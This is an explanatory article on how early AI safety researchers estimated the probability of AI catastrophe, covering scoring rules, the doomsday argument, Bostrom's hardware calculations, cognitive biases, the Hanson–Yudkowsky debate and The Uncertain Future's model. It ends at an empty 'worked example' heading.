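# Probabilistic forecasting of AI risk: how early AI safety researchers estimated the chance of catastrophe

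## What a probability of AI catastrophe is

Probabilistic forecasting of AI risk means estimating the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. Most forecasters mean an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. The cause they discuss most is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across almost all domains. A person's own estimate is informally called p(doom). No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters have no past cases to count, and much of the subject consists of attempts to reach a defensible number without them.

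Three small organisations did much of the early work. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. It came to focus on the dangers of superintelligence and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's survival more generally. Seth Baum and Tony Barrett, who had met at a Society for Risk Analysis conference, founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) as a think tank in 2011.

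They wanted numbers in order to compare risks and to choose what to work on. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, remarked on how little systematic work existed and gave the practical reason for doing more: "we need to know where to focus our efforts". Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, turned the same wish into a formula for the value of an action:

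cost-effectiveness = (probability of catastrophe without the action − probability with it) × severity ÷ cost

If every catastrophe counts as equally severe, programmes to prevent them can be compared by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar. Suppose a $10 million programme would lower the risk from AI from 6% to 5.9%. Spending the same money on a hazard with a total probability of 0.01% could achieve at most a tenth of that reduction, even by eliminating the hazard. The size of a risk therefore limits how much anyone can gain by working on it. But the choice between actions depends on how much each would reduce the risk, which is harder to estimate and can't be worked out from p(doom) alone.

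Funders had the same problem. GiveWell, which advises donors on where to give, spoke to Baum and to Carl Shulman of the Future of Humanity Institute. Its open questions included whether anyone could produce more credible likelihoods for particular catastrophes, and whether a philanthropist should focus on specific risks or on work that applies to all of them, such as general research, advocacy or preparation.

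How reliable the estimate must be depends on its use. Bostrom thought that, given the stakes, even a probability of about 1% would justify serious attention, and a rough estimate is enough for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) hold governments to a higher standard in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do because of a forecast owes them an explanation of the forecast, and that a probability has no authority by itself.

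### Frequencies and degrees of belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the philosophy of statistics separates physical interpretations of probability, such as how often a kind of event occurs, from epistemic ones, such as a person's degree of belief that an event will occur. An insurer who gives a driver a 5% chance of an accident is using a frequency, because about 5 in 100 similar drivers had one.

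Estimating how often an event happens from past frequencies requires repeated observations, usually many of them. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) gives the example of an asteroid of a certain size that has a 0.004 chance of striking the Earth in any year. There is about a 67% chance that a century will pass without a strike (0.996^100), and an estimate based only on that century's record would put the frequency at zero. Researchers can at least study craters and near misses from asteroids, but human extinction has no record at all. The paper quotes Carl Sagan's remark that predictions of human extinction cannot be tested by experiment more than once.

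That leaves subjective probability, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains the idea with a coin that has already landed under someone's hand. The coin is already heads or tails, so "50%" describes the ignorance of the person who has not looked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard way to measure such a belief through bets. Your degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. This definition works less well for the end of the world, because the winner would probably have no use for the money. A man in Britain placed such a bet during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and would have won a million pounds if the world had ended. The usual fix is to ask what price a person considers fair,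 whether or not anyone actually bets.

Subjective probabilities must still be consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 5% to a catastrophe from misaligned AI, 3% to one from deliberate misuse of AI, and 6% to "one or the other", where the two exclude each other. This person has made an arithmetical mistake, and an opponent can profit from it. The opponent sells them the two separate bets for 5 and 3 pence, buys the combined bet from them for 6, and keeps 2 pence whatever happens, because the payoffs cancel. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they call beliefs coherent if they obey the probability axioms and so avoid it. Coherence is a weak test, because a person who puts AI catastrophe at 1% and a person who puts it at 90% can both pass.

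Some philosophers hold that there is also a fact about how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, whatever anyone believes. Even if they are right, a forecaster cannot measure that support and can only report a judgement of it.

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since ruled this out, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk, because the probability was above zero given what people knew at the time, and people can base a decision only on what they know when they make it. Surviving a feared catastrophe also does not prove that the people who worried were wrong, since an estimate of 5% is compatible with the catastrophe happening or not happening.

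### Outcome, period, cause and condition

A probability of catastrophe has a definite meaning only when its author specifies the outcome, the period, the cause and any conditions it assumes. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that setting the probability of existential disaster below 25% "would be misguided". His later paper *Existential Risk* described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical. The first figure has no end date and the second stops at 2100, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the estimated risk fell. Both figures cover every cause, from engineered disease to asteroids, so neither is an estimate of the risk from AI.

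People most easily get confused about which outcome an estimate covers. The online discussion thread *Why is Toby Ord's likelihood of human extinction due to AI so low?* is about an estimate of 1 in 10 in *The Precipice*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. One reply points out that the estimate is for existential catastrophe, which includes extinction but also futures in which people survive and humanity is permanently locked into a bad state, so Ord's probability of extinction must be lower.

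Definitions of catastrophe also differ in the death toll they require. Baum and Barrett collect several definitions of a "global catastrophe". One author requires the death of a quarter of humanity, while Bostrom and Milan Ćirković place the threshold somewhere between ten thousand and ten million deaths. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, use "catastrophic risk" loosely for harm on the scale of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Extinction meets all of these definitions, but an existential catastrophe might not meet them all if humanity permanently loses control and few people die. No fixed factor can therefore convert an estimate for one outcome into an estimate for another.

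A 10% chance of catastrophe over a century corresponds to about 1% over a decade if the danger is the same every year. That assumption looks poor for AI, because the risk from superintelligence is presumably concentrated around the time somebody builds it. A forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2040 and one who expects it in 2090 may agree about the risk over the century but disagree almost completely about the next twenty years.

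Koessler and Schuett adopt a common division of the causes of catastrophe into misuse, accidents and structural risks. In misuse, people intend the harm. In accidents, nobody does. Accidents include misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not want. Structural risks arise from economic and political forces, such as a race between companies. These causes overlap in practice. If two companies racing each other release a misaligned system, a forecaster has to decide whether to count the result as an accident or a structural risk. A person's estimate for misaligned AI alone should be no higher than their estimate for AI of any kind.

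The condition makes the largest difference to the arithmetic. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose someone puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% given that superintelligence exists by 2100, and the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 60%. The unconditional probability adds up the two ways the century can go:

P(catastrophe) = 0.10 × 0.60 + P(catastrophe without superintelligence) × 0.40

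If AI poses no such risk without superintelligence, the second term is zero and the answer is 6%. If weaker AI carries a 1% risk, the answer is 6.4%. Both figures must also use the same deadline, because a superintelligence that appears in 2099 might not cause a catastrophe until the following century.

The calculation also works in reverse. In the passages quoted in the thread, Ord starts from roughly a 1 in 2 chance that AI able to outperform people at almost every task arrives in the coming century. Assuming again that there is no risk without such AI, dividing his 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe by that half gives a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Both figures express Ord's view, but "10%" and "20%" would look like two people's estimates if quoted without their conditions.

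Two forecasters can give the same probability of catastrophe for different reasons. A forecaster who thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of being built, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, arrives at 6%. So does one who thinks those chances are 10% and 60%. If a breakthrough then convinced both that superintelligence was certain to be built, the first would move to 10% and the second to 60%.

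Beard and colleagues point out that multiplying a group's median probability of superintelligence by its median probability of catastrophe given superintelligence can give a result that differs a lot from the group's median probability of catastrophe. For example, three people might put the probability of superintelligence at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the probability of catastrophe given superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, so their product is 25%. But the three people's overall probabilities of catastrophe are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

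An estimate also depends on a less visible assumption about what people will do to reduce the danger. Beard and colleagues read most risk estimates as "business as usual" figures, which assume that these efforts continue at about their present level. An author who assumes nobody will make any effort will give a higher number, and one who expects the estimate itself to alarm people into action may give a lower one.

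### Calibration, discrimination and scores

Even when a forecast is definite, we can rarely tell whether that single forecast is good. Calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 10% of the events they call 10% likely occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

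A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster gives a 60% chance on 40 of those days and a 10% chance on the other 60, and it rains on 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated and far more useful.

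Scoring rules combine the two qualities in one figure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The always-30% forecaster averages 0.21 and the colleague 0.15. One version of the logarithmic score, in which lower is also better, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here are both scores for forecasts of 1% and 5%.

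| Forecast | Brier, event does not happen | Brier, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not happen | Logarithmic, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

When the event does not happen, the 1% forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.0024, which is no evidence that 1% was the better estimate. If the true probability was 5%, the 1% forecast would still score better 95 times out of 100. It takes a long series of questions to show the difference. Over a hundred such questions with five events, someone who always said 5% would have a Brier total of 4.75, compared with 4.91 for someone who always said 1%. The logarithmic totals would be about 19.9 and 24.0, and lower is better on both measures. Under either rule, forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe.

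The logarithmic rule punishes misplaced confidence much more harshly. As Narayanan and Kapoor note, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. They say this is why Metaculus, a forecasting website, adopted the rule.

An estimate of AI catastrophe cannot be checked against the outcomes of a hundred similar questions, and nobody would survive an extinction to score it. Readers can check only the forecaster's record on other matters, and there is less of this evidence than there could be. According to Beard and colleagues, a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who had published personal estimates of existential risk reported any such training.

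### Where the numbers come from

A forecaster can defend an estimate with a reference class, a model or judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the methods in roughly this way, calling them inductive, deductive and subjective, and think that all three fail for AI.

A reference class is the set of past cases whose frequency a forecaster uses to estimate a probability. For existential risk from AI, people have proposed the extinctions of animal species, transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to estimate whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, argues that even political events that look unique can have useful reference classes. A Greek exit from the eurozone looked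 unique in 2015, but it could also be classed with failed negotiations or withdrawals from international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness comes in degrees, but they consider extinction from AI far more unusual than Tetlock's hardest cases. That seems right, though a loose reference class can still give forecasters a starting point to adjust.

Modellers derive the probability from assumptions about how the event would happen. This works well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. For events without such a regularity, a modeller can break the catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, or draw the causes as a fault tree, a diagram that joins them by AND and OR gates. Laying out the steps lets critics challenge them one at a time,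 but it does not guarantee agreement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on more transmissible influenza viruses sets off a pandemic. The estimates differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, although both were made with the same simple model.

The remaining method is judgement, and estimates of AI risk have relied mostly on it. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the sources they reviewed, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. They rated individual judgement as easy to use but very poor at handling uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more bluntly that a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and that calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid showing one.

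In practice the three overlap, because a model of superintelligence needs probabilities for its branches, and where no data exist these come from someone's judgement. GCRI's page *Risk & Decision Analysis* says the group is willing to give numbers, but only on "a sufficiently rigorous basis". This puts it between those who would quantify everything and those who would not quantify anything this uncertain. It has applied its methods mainly to AI and nuclear war.

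## Trend lines, the doomsday argument and personal estimates, 1965–2008

The earliest forecasters in this field predicted when machines would surpass people but didn't estimate the probability of catastrophe. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early, and later added that it must be docile enough to tell people how to control it, but he didn't estimate how likely it was to be docile.

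Later forecasters could extrapolate from the steady rate at which computers had been getting faster for decades. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, relied largely on this trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. Nobody can score this forecast properly, because "surprised" could mean a 20% chance or a 1% chance of a date outside that window. He also listed the physical extinction of humanity as a possible result, again without a probability.

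Forecasters can get a date from a hardware trend only if they know how much computing power is needed. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, so the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, closing a thousandfold gap takes 15 years and a ten-billionfold gap takes 50. Vinge thought that if the gap was that large, hardware progress might stall before closing it, and the singularity might never happen.

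In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain. He started with the retina, because engineers had written programs that do a similar job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with about a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per point, which makes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions a second. Scaling by neurons instead would give 10^12, a hundredth as many, because the brain has about 100 billion neurons and the retina about 100 million.

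The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the trend backwards, through transistors and vacuum tubes to electromechanical relays, to argue that exponential growth had already continued through several changes of technology. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity*, he expected the singularity around 2045. He tied it to when the combined power of all computers would exceed that of human brains, a different threshold from one computer matching one brain.

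### Bostrom's hardware calculation

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, combined a low and a high estimate of the brain's computing power with the growth of supercomputers. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as the low estimate. For the high one he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron individually:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10^17

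He rounded this to 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. The number of doublings still needed is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to that speed.

| Operations per second needed | Doublings from 1997 | Bostrom's date, doubling every 12 months | Bostrom's date, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2008 |
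| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2015 | 2024 |

Sixteen doublings would end in about 2014 or 2022. Bostrom gives later dates, which fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17, which takes 17.3 doublings to reach.

The method is attractive because computing power grows exponentially, so a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power moves the date by only 10 to 15 years. But Bostrom trusted Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, for only about another fifteen years, and his dates for the high estimate fall after that. He also allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get machines as powerful as the best supercomputers.

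For software, Bostrom had no trend to extend, so he argued from neuroscience. When experimenters rerouted visual input to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that a few general learning rules might produce most of what the cortex does, and that researchers would only need to discover those rules and the brain's initial structure. He guessed this would take about fifteen years, until about 2012, and called the estimate "a wild guess".

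Bostrom's forecast did well on hardware. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, within the period he had predicted for the low estimate. In a later article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, he used a slower doubling time of two years and expected supercomputers to reach the high estimate before 2019. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10^17 in 2018. Yet in 2005, when computers had already passed the low estimate, Bostrom could report no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence, which also requires knowing what program to run.

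His calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to find that program. A brain takes years of experience to become competent, and evolution took far longer to produce its initial structure. The target also depends on how finely the brain is simulated. Bostrom noted in 2005 that simulating a whole brain in the detail the Blue Brain project intended would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, a hundred times his high estimate.

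Finally, a range of dates doesn't show how likely the forecaster thinks it is. In his abstract, Bostrom said he would outline the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, and some readers could easily have taken this as a prediction. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to present one side, and that he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%. In the paper, he gives no probability that superintelligence would turn out badly, and he treats it as contentious whether programmers could guarantee its harmlessness.

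### The doomsday argument

Beard and colleagues relate that several philosophers and physicists, including Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie, developed the doomsday argument. It infers how long humanity will last from our own position in human history, without using any facts about technology.

Suppose an urn holds either 10 balls or 1,000 balls, numbered from 1, and you draw number 7. The chance of that draw is 1 in 10 if the urn holds 10 balls and 1 in 1,000 if it holds 1,000, so the draw is strong evidence that it holds 10. The doomsday argument treats your place in the order of human births as such a draw. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that you give the smaller total a 5% probability before considering your birth rank. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence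 under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to add up to 100%.

| Total number of humans | Prior | Chance of having your birth rank | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 5% | 1 in 200 billion | 2.5 × 10^-13 | 98.1% |
| 200 trillion | 95% | 1 in 200 trillion | 4.75 × 10^-15 | 1.9% |

A 5% suspicion has become near certainty. The result still depends on the prior, though. Someone who began with 0.1% would end at 50%.

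The main objection is that you should also take your own existence into account. According to the self-indication assumption, you are more likely to exist if more people exist, so you should weight each hypothesis by the number of people it contains. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so this weighting cuts the probability of the smaller one from 5% to about 0.005%. Taking your birth rank into account then multiplies the odds of the smaller total by a thousand, which brings its probability back to 5% and leaves your estimate of doomsday unchanged.

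Bostrom replies with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the cosmos that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts the self-indication assumption would tell them not to bother running an experiment to decide between the theories, since the one with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. Many people find this absurd, but philosophers have not settled the matter. A forecaster who rejects the doomsday argument has to accept the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion or find another fault in the doomsday argument.

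Even people who accept the doomsday argument can learn little from it about AI risk. If 200 billion humans will ever live, another 100 billion are still to be born, which would take more than 700 years at about 130 million births a year. "Doom soon" in this example is therefore compatible with a safe century. The argument also doesn't identify a cause of extinction, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how much of the risk comes from AI.

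The result also depends on whether people count births or years. Gott counted years. He assumed with 95% confidence that the present falls in the middle 95% of humanity's existence. If humanity is 200,000 years old, it then has between 5,100 and 7.8 million years left, the range that Aird (2020) records in a database of published risk estimates. The same reasoning gives a 0.05% probability of extinction in the next century (100 ÷ 200,100). Counting births, with 100 billion so far and perhaps 13 billion in the coming century, gives about 12% (13 ÷ 113). A later version by the physicist Fergus Simpson, also in Aird's database, gives a risk of 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century.

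Beard and colleagues rate such arguments very low on rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, but see a role for them in setting a prior. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm because evidence soon outweighs it. Evidence about extinction is so scarce that the prior can determine much of the answer, so a better way to choose it would help.

### Leslie, Bostrom and Rees

Leslie used the argument as a starting point that he adjusted for the evidence. His estimate and two others from the following years became the best-known numbers for the total risk to humanity.

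| Author | Outcome | Period | Probability | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie (1996) | Human extinction | Next five centuries | 30% or more | A prior from the doomsday argument, adjusted for evidence |
| Bostrom (2002) | Existential disaster | No end date | 25% or more | Apparently a prior from similar arguments, adjusted for "the balance of evidence" |
| Rees (2003) | End of our present civilisation on Earth | To the end of this century | 50% or more | Personal judgement, offered as a scientist's warning |

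The philosopher Leslie called the probability of surviving five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", and the table's 30% is the remainder. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote that the odds of civilisation surviving the century were "no better than fifty-fifty". His book discusses terrorism, accidents and environmental disaster, but Beard and colleagues cite his number as an example of an opinion given without clear reasoning. The table's wording of the outcomes and periods comes from Aird, who noted that he had not properly read any of the three original works.

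If the danger were the same every year, Leslie's estimate would be about 0.07% a year and Rees's about 0.7%. Someone could consistently accept both, because civilisation could collapse while people survive. Aird also warns that the estimators had often read one another's estimates or talked to one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

None of the three figures is specific to AI. The July 2008 poll at an Oxford conference produced a median estimate for extinction from superintelligence. Rowe and Beard (2018) describe the poll as an informal survey in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*.

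### The conjunction fallacy and other biases

In the same year Yudkowsky published *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, a chapter that gave reasons to distrust numbers produced by judgement. The most important for AI forecasting is the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. They can't be, because every case in which both happen is also a case in which each one happens.

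The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although its question described only one of the ways the suspension could happen. An invasion gives the suspension a cause, which makes the story easier to believe.

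Some critics reply that people in such experiments misread the question, for instance by taking "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion". Another experiment that Yudkowsky describes is harder to explain this way. Students chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one inside it, so it is the worse bet, yet 65% of the 125 students chose it. The extra green made the sequence look more typical of the die.

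A detailed story about how AI destroys humanity can persuade readers for the same reason. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all five happen is only 33%. But people also tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of many things goes wrong. If five independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 41%. A forecaster who lowers the probability of one vivid scenario to correct for the conjunction fallacy may still estimate too low a total risk, because they haven't thought of the other routes.

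The other biases Yudkowsky described also affect estimates in different ways, so knowing about them does not tell a forecaster whether to raise or lower an estimate. People judge how likely events are by how easily they can remember examples, a habit called the availability heuristic. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so this should make estimates of its probability too low. Overconfidence makes estimates too extreme, whether high or low. In one set of experiments, about 43% of the right answers fell outside ranges that people were 98% sure contained them. Scope neglect, the failure of concern to grow with the size of a harm, affects how much people care about a risk more than how probable they think it is. In one study, people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds and about $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky also warned that people could use a list of biases to dismiss only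 the arguments they already disliked.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

Kahneman had also proposed a general remedy for bad judgement, which he called the outside view. The forecaster ignores the details of the case and looks at how similar cases turned out. A forecast based on the details is called the inside view. Kahneman's example was a team writing a school textbook, whose members expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that similar teams had taken seven to ten years, if they finished at all, and this team took about eight.

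In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about Good's intelligence explosion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Both expected AI to transform the world, but they disagreed about whether one project's AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake everyone else, perhaps within days or weeks. This affects the risk because a single system with that much power could impose its goals on everybody, while many systems of similar ability could hold one another in check.

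Hanson took the outside view. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 1,000 years after they took up farming and about every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold and then about 65-fold. Another acceleration of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought this growth would happen across a whole economy. Farming and industry had spread through copying, trade and migration, and no village or factory got far enough ahead to take over the world. He also argued that progress usually consists of many small innovations, most of which any one group must get from others. An AI project that cut itself off would lose access to them. His strongest point was that economists had tested their ideas about growth on real data, while nobody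 had tested Yudkowsky's ideas about self-improving minds.

Yudkowsky replied that the earlier transitions were the wrong comparison. Farmers and industrialists had better tools and more knowledge than hunters, but essentially the same brains. An AI that rewrites its own program changes the thing that makes the discoveries, so each improvement can help it find the next. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where adding uranium made little visible difference until each fission caused, on average, more than one further fission, and the reaction then grew by itself. Physicists predicted that threshold because they understood the mechanism; nobody could have predicted it from the earlier trend. He also pointed to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to the brains of our ape ancestors led to an enormous increase in ability. He thought this kind of reasoning could support the broad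 conclusion that self-improvement would be abrupt, but couldn't predict when it would happen.

Hanson's case is weaker than his figures suggest, because two past accelerations are little evidence about a third, and his choice of comparison already assumes that AI belongs in the series. Forecasters still disagree about which past cases to compare with an AI catastrophe. But Yudkowsky's case depends on a quantity he could not measure. Suppose each improvement enables another that is r times as large. If r is 0.5, the gains add up to twice the original improvement, and if it is 0.9, to ten times. If r is 1 or more, the gains grow without limit until something else intervenes. The physicists who built the reactor could measure the equivalent number as they added uranium, but in 2008 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a self-improving AI on which to measure r.

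## The Uncertain Future and later models of when AI arrives, 2008–2026

In the summer of 2008, a few months before Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion, a small team at the Singularity Institute wrote most of a web application called The Uncertain Future. It asked users for probabilities about computers, brains, wars and genetics, and calculated from their answers when they should expect human-level AI, by which the team meant AI that solves problems and pursues goals in the world about as well as a person does. The team presented the application at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain in July 2009 and released it that December.

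In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented at the conference, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) objected to describing the future of AI as one detailed story. So many uncertain things affect AI that a forecaster needs a great many scenarios to cover the plausible outcomes, but the best-known futurists offered one each. Even forecasters who consider several scenarios put too much confidence in the ones they can easily picture, as Yudkowsky's chapter on biases had warned. The team didn't trust trend lines alone either, because a trend can break when the conditions behind it change.

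A story made of several likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users found from their own answers that the future they thought of as the main one had less than half of their total probability.

Some users doubted that they could give probabilities for technologies nobody had built. In The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the developers replied that people crossing a road look out for cars but not for falling anvils, although they have never counted how often anvils fall. They added that someone who gives an event a 5% chance, and later learns enough to lower it to one in a million, has little to regret, since a 5% forecast already implies that better information will usually bring it close to zero. Someone who starts at one in a million and later has to move to 5% has probably made a serious error, because if the first estimate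 was sound, the chance of ever having to raise it that far is at most 1 in 50,000.

### From beliefs to dates

The application's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, lists four groups of questions: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it will take under business as usual, what happens if a nuclear war or another catastrophe interrupts the research, and what happens if people find ways to speed up the research by enhancing researchers' brains.

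A continuous-time Bayesian network connected the answers. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on those of its direct causes. In the continuous-time kind, a variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on its causes. The developers fixed the graph, and users supplied the probabilities or chose ones based on experts' views. For the question of when Moore's law would level off, a user could load a distribution based on the views of an Intel executive who expected it to continue through 2029, or of Gordon Moore, who had expected a fundamental limit between about 2015 and 2025.

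The developers explained the calculation in a series of mathematical notes. The first, *A5 Math*, covers AI made by copying the workings of the brain in software. Such AI exists in a given year if three things are true:

P(brain-like AI by 2030) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware by 2030) × P(enough knowledge of the brain by 2030)

A user who gave these 90%, 80% and 50% would get 36%.

The application calculated the hardware probability from users' estimates. A project has enough hardware if its budget, multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys, exceeds the computing power that brain-like AI needs. Users gave a range for each quantity, and the application treated the ranges as lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This suits estimates that are uncertain by powers of ten, and it makes division easy. Suppose someone thinks the AI needs 10^18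 operations a second, give or take a factor of 100, and that the best-funded project will have $10^8, give or take a factor of 10. The median estimate of the computing power a dollar must buy is then 10^18 / 10^8 = 10^10 operations a second, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2, powers of ten. The project has a 50% chance of having enough hardware when a dollar buys that much, and about an 81% chance when a dollar buys a hundred times as much.

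The budget in this calculation was uncertain but constant from year to year. That looks like a serious simplification now that companies have increased their spending on AI so quickly.

Dates also followed a lognormal distribution, measured in years from 1950, when serious work on AI began. If a user's median for some advance was 2040, or 90 years after 1950, and the spread was a factor of 1.5, the range within one standard deviation of the median was 2010 to 2085. The range extended further after the median than before it, as it should for a project that can be delayed indefinitely.

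The next note, *A6 Math*, adds AI that doesn't copy the brain, for which users gave a distribution of dates. It combines the two routes as if they were independent, by adding their probabilities and subtracting the chance that both succeed. A user who thinks there's a 90% chance that AI is possible at all, and gives each route a 70% chance of succeeding by 2070, gets 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.49 = 91%, which is higher than the chance that AI is possible. The routes aren't independent, because if AI is impossible they both fail.

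*A8 Math* treats catastrophes more carefully. Users gave the yearly rate of nuclear war, and of all other disasters that would set back science worldwide, for 2010 and for 2070. The model also included a fixed "disaster-proneness", so that a world that was unexpectedly dangerous in 2010 would still be so in 2070. As a result, someone who is unsure how dangerous the world is should expect a lower total risk than someone who is certain of the same average yearly risk. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability, and never changes. The chance of at least one disaster over sixty years is 6% in the safer world and 68% in the more dangerous one, which average 37%. A certain risk of 1% a year, the same yearly average, gives 45%.

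The model counted the contribution of enhanced researchers in "research years". *A9 Math* assumes 100,000 ordinary researchers and adds, from age 20, people whose parents had selected their embryos for scientific ability. If 10,000 such people each did the work of five ordinary researchers, the workforce would equal 150,000 ordinary researchers, and science would advance 18 months per calendar year. Other enhancements multiplied the total further. The note assumes that a million researchers working for one year achieve as much as a thousand working for a thousand years, which is hard to believe because many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

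The last note, *A10 Math*, calculates the probability that AI or a disaster has ended business as usual by a given year. The calculation stops at AI, a catastrophe or 2070, whichever comes first.

### A worked example

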